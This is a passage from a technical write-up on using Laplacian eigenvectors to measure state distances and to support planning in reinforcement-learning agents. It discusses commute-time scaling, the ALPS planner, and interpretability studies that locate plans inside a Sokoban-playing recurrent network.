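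They also compared two ways of building the graph from experience. The first records only whether the agent has ever made each transition, which gives the eigenvectors of a uniform random walk once the agent has tried them all. The second counts how often the agent made each transition, which gives the eigenvectors of its average behaviour during training. The first worked better. The agent spends most of its time on routes to the current goal, so the counts partly reflect its habits. This also matters to interpretability researchers who build reference eigenvectors from an agent's recorded play.

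The guarantee fails when there are penalties as well as rewards, as with the mouse that never reaches its cheese. Suppose the mouse's room is a single square, joined to the cheese by a two-square corridor with lava on both sides. With γ = 0.9, the random walker's values are −0.49 in the room, −0.70 in the first corridor square and −0.41 in the second. The mouse stays in the room because the first corridor square has a lower value. If it started in that square, it would walk on to the cheese, because the second corridor square has a higher value than the room.

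A planner that knew what each action does would consider walking straight through and find that doing so from the room is worth 0.81. This planner could have exactly the same eigenvectors as the timid mouse. Mazes like this, where the random walker's values favor the wrong direction, are therefore better tests of planning than mazes where only the goal moves.

### Measuring how far apart two states are

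Eigenvectors can still help a planner by showing which states are close to each other, as in Spectral Line Navigation. But the straight-line distance between eigenvector coordinates can be misleading. *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) showed that, in its mazes, this distance sometimes grew while the agent was walking towards its goal.

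The four-room corridor shows why. If every eigenvector has length 1 and the researcher uses all of them, any two different rooms are √2 apart. Raw distances differ only when the researcher leaves some eigenvectors out. With just the two smoothest non-constant eigenvectors, room 4 appears closer to room 1 than room 3 does.

Wang and colleagues solve this by dividing each eigenvector of the Laplacian D − W by the square root of its eigenvalue. The squared distance between two states is then proportional to the commute time, the average number of steps a random walk takes to get from one to the other and back.

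| from room 1 to | raw distance, two eigenvectors | raw distance, all three | scaled distance squared, two | scaled distance squared, all three | commute time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| room 2 | 1.07 | 1.41 | 0.75 | 1 | 8 |
| room 3 | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.96 | 2 | 16 |
| room 4 | 1.31 | 1.41 | 2.91 | 3 | 24 |

The scaling gives the smoothest patterns the most weight, so leaving out the others does less harm. The error in the commute time is at most a constant times the sum of 1/λ over the missing eigenvectors, which are the ones with the largest λ. Wang and colleagues gave agents extra reward for getting closer to a goal. Agents using the scaled distance reached the same performance as those using the raw distance in less than half as many steps.

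Commute time still measures distance by how long a random walker takes. Two rooms joined by a narrow door are far apart by this measure because the walker seldom finds the door, even if an agent that knows the way could walk straight through. Commute time is also the same in both directions, so it can't show that a journey is easy one way and impossible the other.

### A planner built on eigenvectors

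*Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* uses the scaled coordinates in a full planning system called ALPS. It learns from recorded movements, without further practice in the environment, and has several parts:

1. ALLO learns the eigenvectors and their eigenvalues.
2. A clustering algorithm groups states that are close in the scaled coordinates, and ALPS links two groups if the recordings contain frequent moves between them.
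3. Given a goal, Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, picks a chain of groups leading to it.
4. To get to the next group, ALPS proposes sequences of actions, predicts their results with a separate forward model, and prefers the sequences that stay closest to the group's centre. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and then plans again.

The first comparison was with PcLast, a similar planner that learns its coordinates from a different objective. In a spiral maze, without any intermediate groups, planning succeeded 91% of the time with ALPS's coordinates and 35% with PcLast's. Straight-line distance is a poor guide to path length in a spiral, so ALPS's high success rate indicates that the eigenvectors had captured the walls.

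The researchers then tested ALPS on OGBench, a set of simulated robot tasks in which model-free methods had done best until then. One task was to steer a four-legged robot through a giant maze after learning only from recordings of short trips. ALPS succeeded 92% of the time, while the best of six model-free methods succeeded 2% of the time. In the large version of that maze, removing the chain of groups reduced ALPS's success rate from 95% to 11%.

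ALPS did badly where the assumptions behind its eigenvectors fail. Some mazes have teleporters that may send the agent to a place it can't leave. ALLO symmetrises the dynamics, so it represents a teleporter's entrance and exits as close together, and ALPS tends to take a risk it should avoid. In one such maze it succeeded 13% of the time, compared with 44% for the best alternative. On a task with two cubes to move, it succeeded only 2% of the time, compared with 40% for the best alternative. Its eigenvectors describe the positions of both cubes at once, so the same movement of one cube is represented very differently when the other cube is somewhere else.

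In ALPS, the eigenvectors supply distances and subgoals, while the forward model and the two search procedures do the planning. Finding similar coordinates in a trained agent would show that it has a good map for planning, but the researcher would still have to find something that does the search to show that the agent plans. Klindt and colleagues' planning theorem doesn't show this either, because it assumes a planner.

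### Missing doors and missing actions

A planner also needs local detail, which the low-frequency eigenvectors leave out. For example, suppose a walker moves through two parallel corridors of ten rooms each, with a door between every pair of opposite rooms. At each step it picks one of four directions at random and stays put if the way is blocked. The three smoothest non-constant eigenvectors change along the corridors but have the same value in opposite rooms.

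Locking the door between the two fifth rooms increases the distance between them from one step to three, but it doesn't change these three eigenvectors or their eigenvalues. The Laplacian measures differences across links, and each of these eigenvectors had the same value on both sides of this one. The lock first shows up in the fourth eigenvector, which has opposite signs on the two sides of the door and fades quickly with distance from it.

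Hazards can disappear in the same way. If one of the fifth rooms has a penalty of 1, the best approximation using the constant pattern and these three eigenvectors puts a penalty of 0.16 in both fifth rooms. A planner with only these patterns couldn't tell which corridor was dangerous or which one it was in. Shortcuts between distant states are easier to detect, because those states have very different values in the smooth patterns.

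The random walker's P averages over actions, so even all of its eigenvectors together can't show which action causes which move. Suppose someone swaps the controls in the four-room corridor, so that "left" moves the agent right and "right" moves it left. P and its eigenvectors stay the same, but every plan made for the old controls now leads to the wrong end.

Even with the controls in place, the smooth patterns don't describe single actions well. One step to the right turns the end-to-end pattern of 0.92, 0.38, −0.38, −0.92 into 0.38, −0.38, −0.92, −0.92, which is not a combination of the constant and end-to-end patterns. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues point out that this problem arises generally in mazes with walls, since going right and then up can end somewhere different from going up and then right. A researcher looking for planning should therefore probably use eigenvectors over state-action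 pairs, as that group does, or fit a separate transition map for each action.

### Finding a plan inside a network

The best evidence that a model-free agent plans comes from work that looks for the plan itself. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent is a recurrent network that updates its memory three times before each move. It counted as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

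The researchers trained linear classifiers to predict, from the agent's memory at one square, whether the agent would later step onto that square and from which side, and whether it would push a box off that square and in which direction. These classifiers did far better than ones that saw only the puzzle. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed when they ran into an obstacle. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the routes predicted its later actions better.

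They then edited the memory to make the agent prefer a longer route. In levels with a long and a short walking route, editing the last layer worked in 98.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for edits along random directions. For pushing a box along the longer route, the rates were 80.6% and 4.1%. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found a similar plan that predicted a network's actions about 50 steps ahead.

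Later work studied how the network builds the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) found that the plan is visible in individual channels of the network. Each channel is a grid of activations with one number per square, and a high activation in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. Erasing what 59 such channels had carried over from earlier steps cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels.

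The weights between these channels extend a route by one square in the channel's direction, so they encode how each action changes a position, which P loses by averaging over actions. Negative activations at walls stop a route and can travel back along it, erasing its last few squares and letting another route take over. After Taufeeque and colleagues made the weights between channels 1.4 times stronger, a network trained on 10 × 10 boards could solve a 40 × 40 level.

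All of this would have been hard to find through a comparison with eigenvectors. In a Sokoban level with 40 open squares, the player and four boxes can be arranged in about 3.3 million ways, and each level has its own graph of these arrangements. Many pushes cannot be undone, and symmetrising the graph would hide this, the main danger of the game. A route also consists of particular squares, so much of it is local detail. These networks, however, apply the same weights to every square, which makes a plan laid out on a grid easy to learn and to find. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* leaves open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

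### What an eigenvector intervention would have to show

If we edited the end-to-end direction in the corridor and the agent then acted as though it were in room 4, that wouldn't be enough to show that it plans, because an agent that only reacts to its position would do the same.

An eigenvector is a pattern over many states, but while the agent is in one room, its network produces only that room's entries. The researcher assembles the rest of the pattern by recording the network when the agent is in the other rooms. An agent that plans a route must represent rooms it isn't in before it moves. In the ring of seven rooms, the researcher could train a readout of the eigenvector coordinates, then check whether the coordinates of rooms 3, 2 and 1 appear while the agent is still in room 4, perhaps one after another as the network updates its memory. The coordinates of rooms 5, 6 and 7 should also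 appear, at least sometimes, because planning involves evaluating routes that the agent then rejects.

The intervention would change one of those imagined rooms without changing how the agent represents its own position or the goal. Suppose the network represents room 2 and is about to represent room 1. If the researcher replaces the coordinates of room 1 with those of room 2, as though the door had not opened, a planner should turn towards room 5 on its next move, while an agent with a cached forecast should go to room 3 as usual. Edits of the same size in random directions should rarely have this effect, and the same should be true of the original edit if it is made after the agent has chosen.

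The reverse edit should work too. If the door is locked and the agent has just found out, changing the imagined step so that it succeeds should send the agent back towards room 3. A network that passed both tests would be using the eigenvector coordinates to work out where its actions lead. If it failed either test, the agent might still be planning using some other representation, as the Sokoban networks do.
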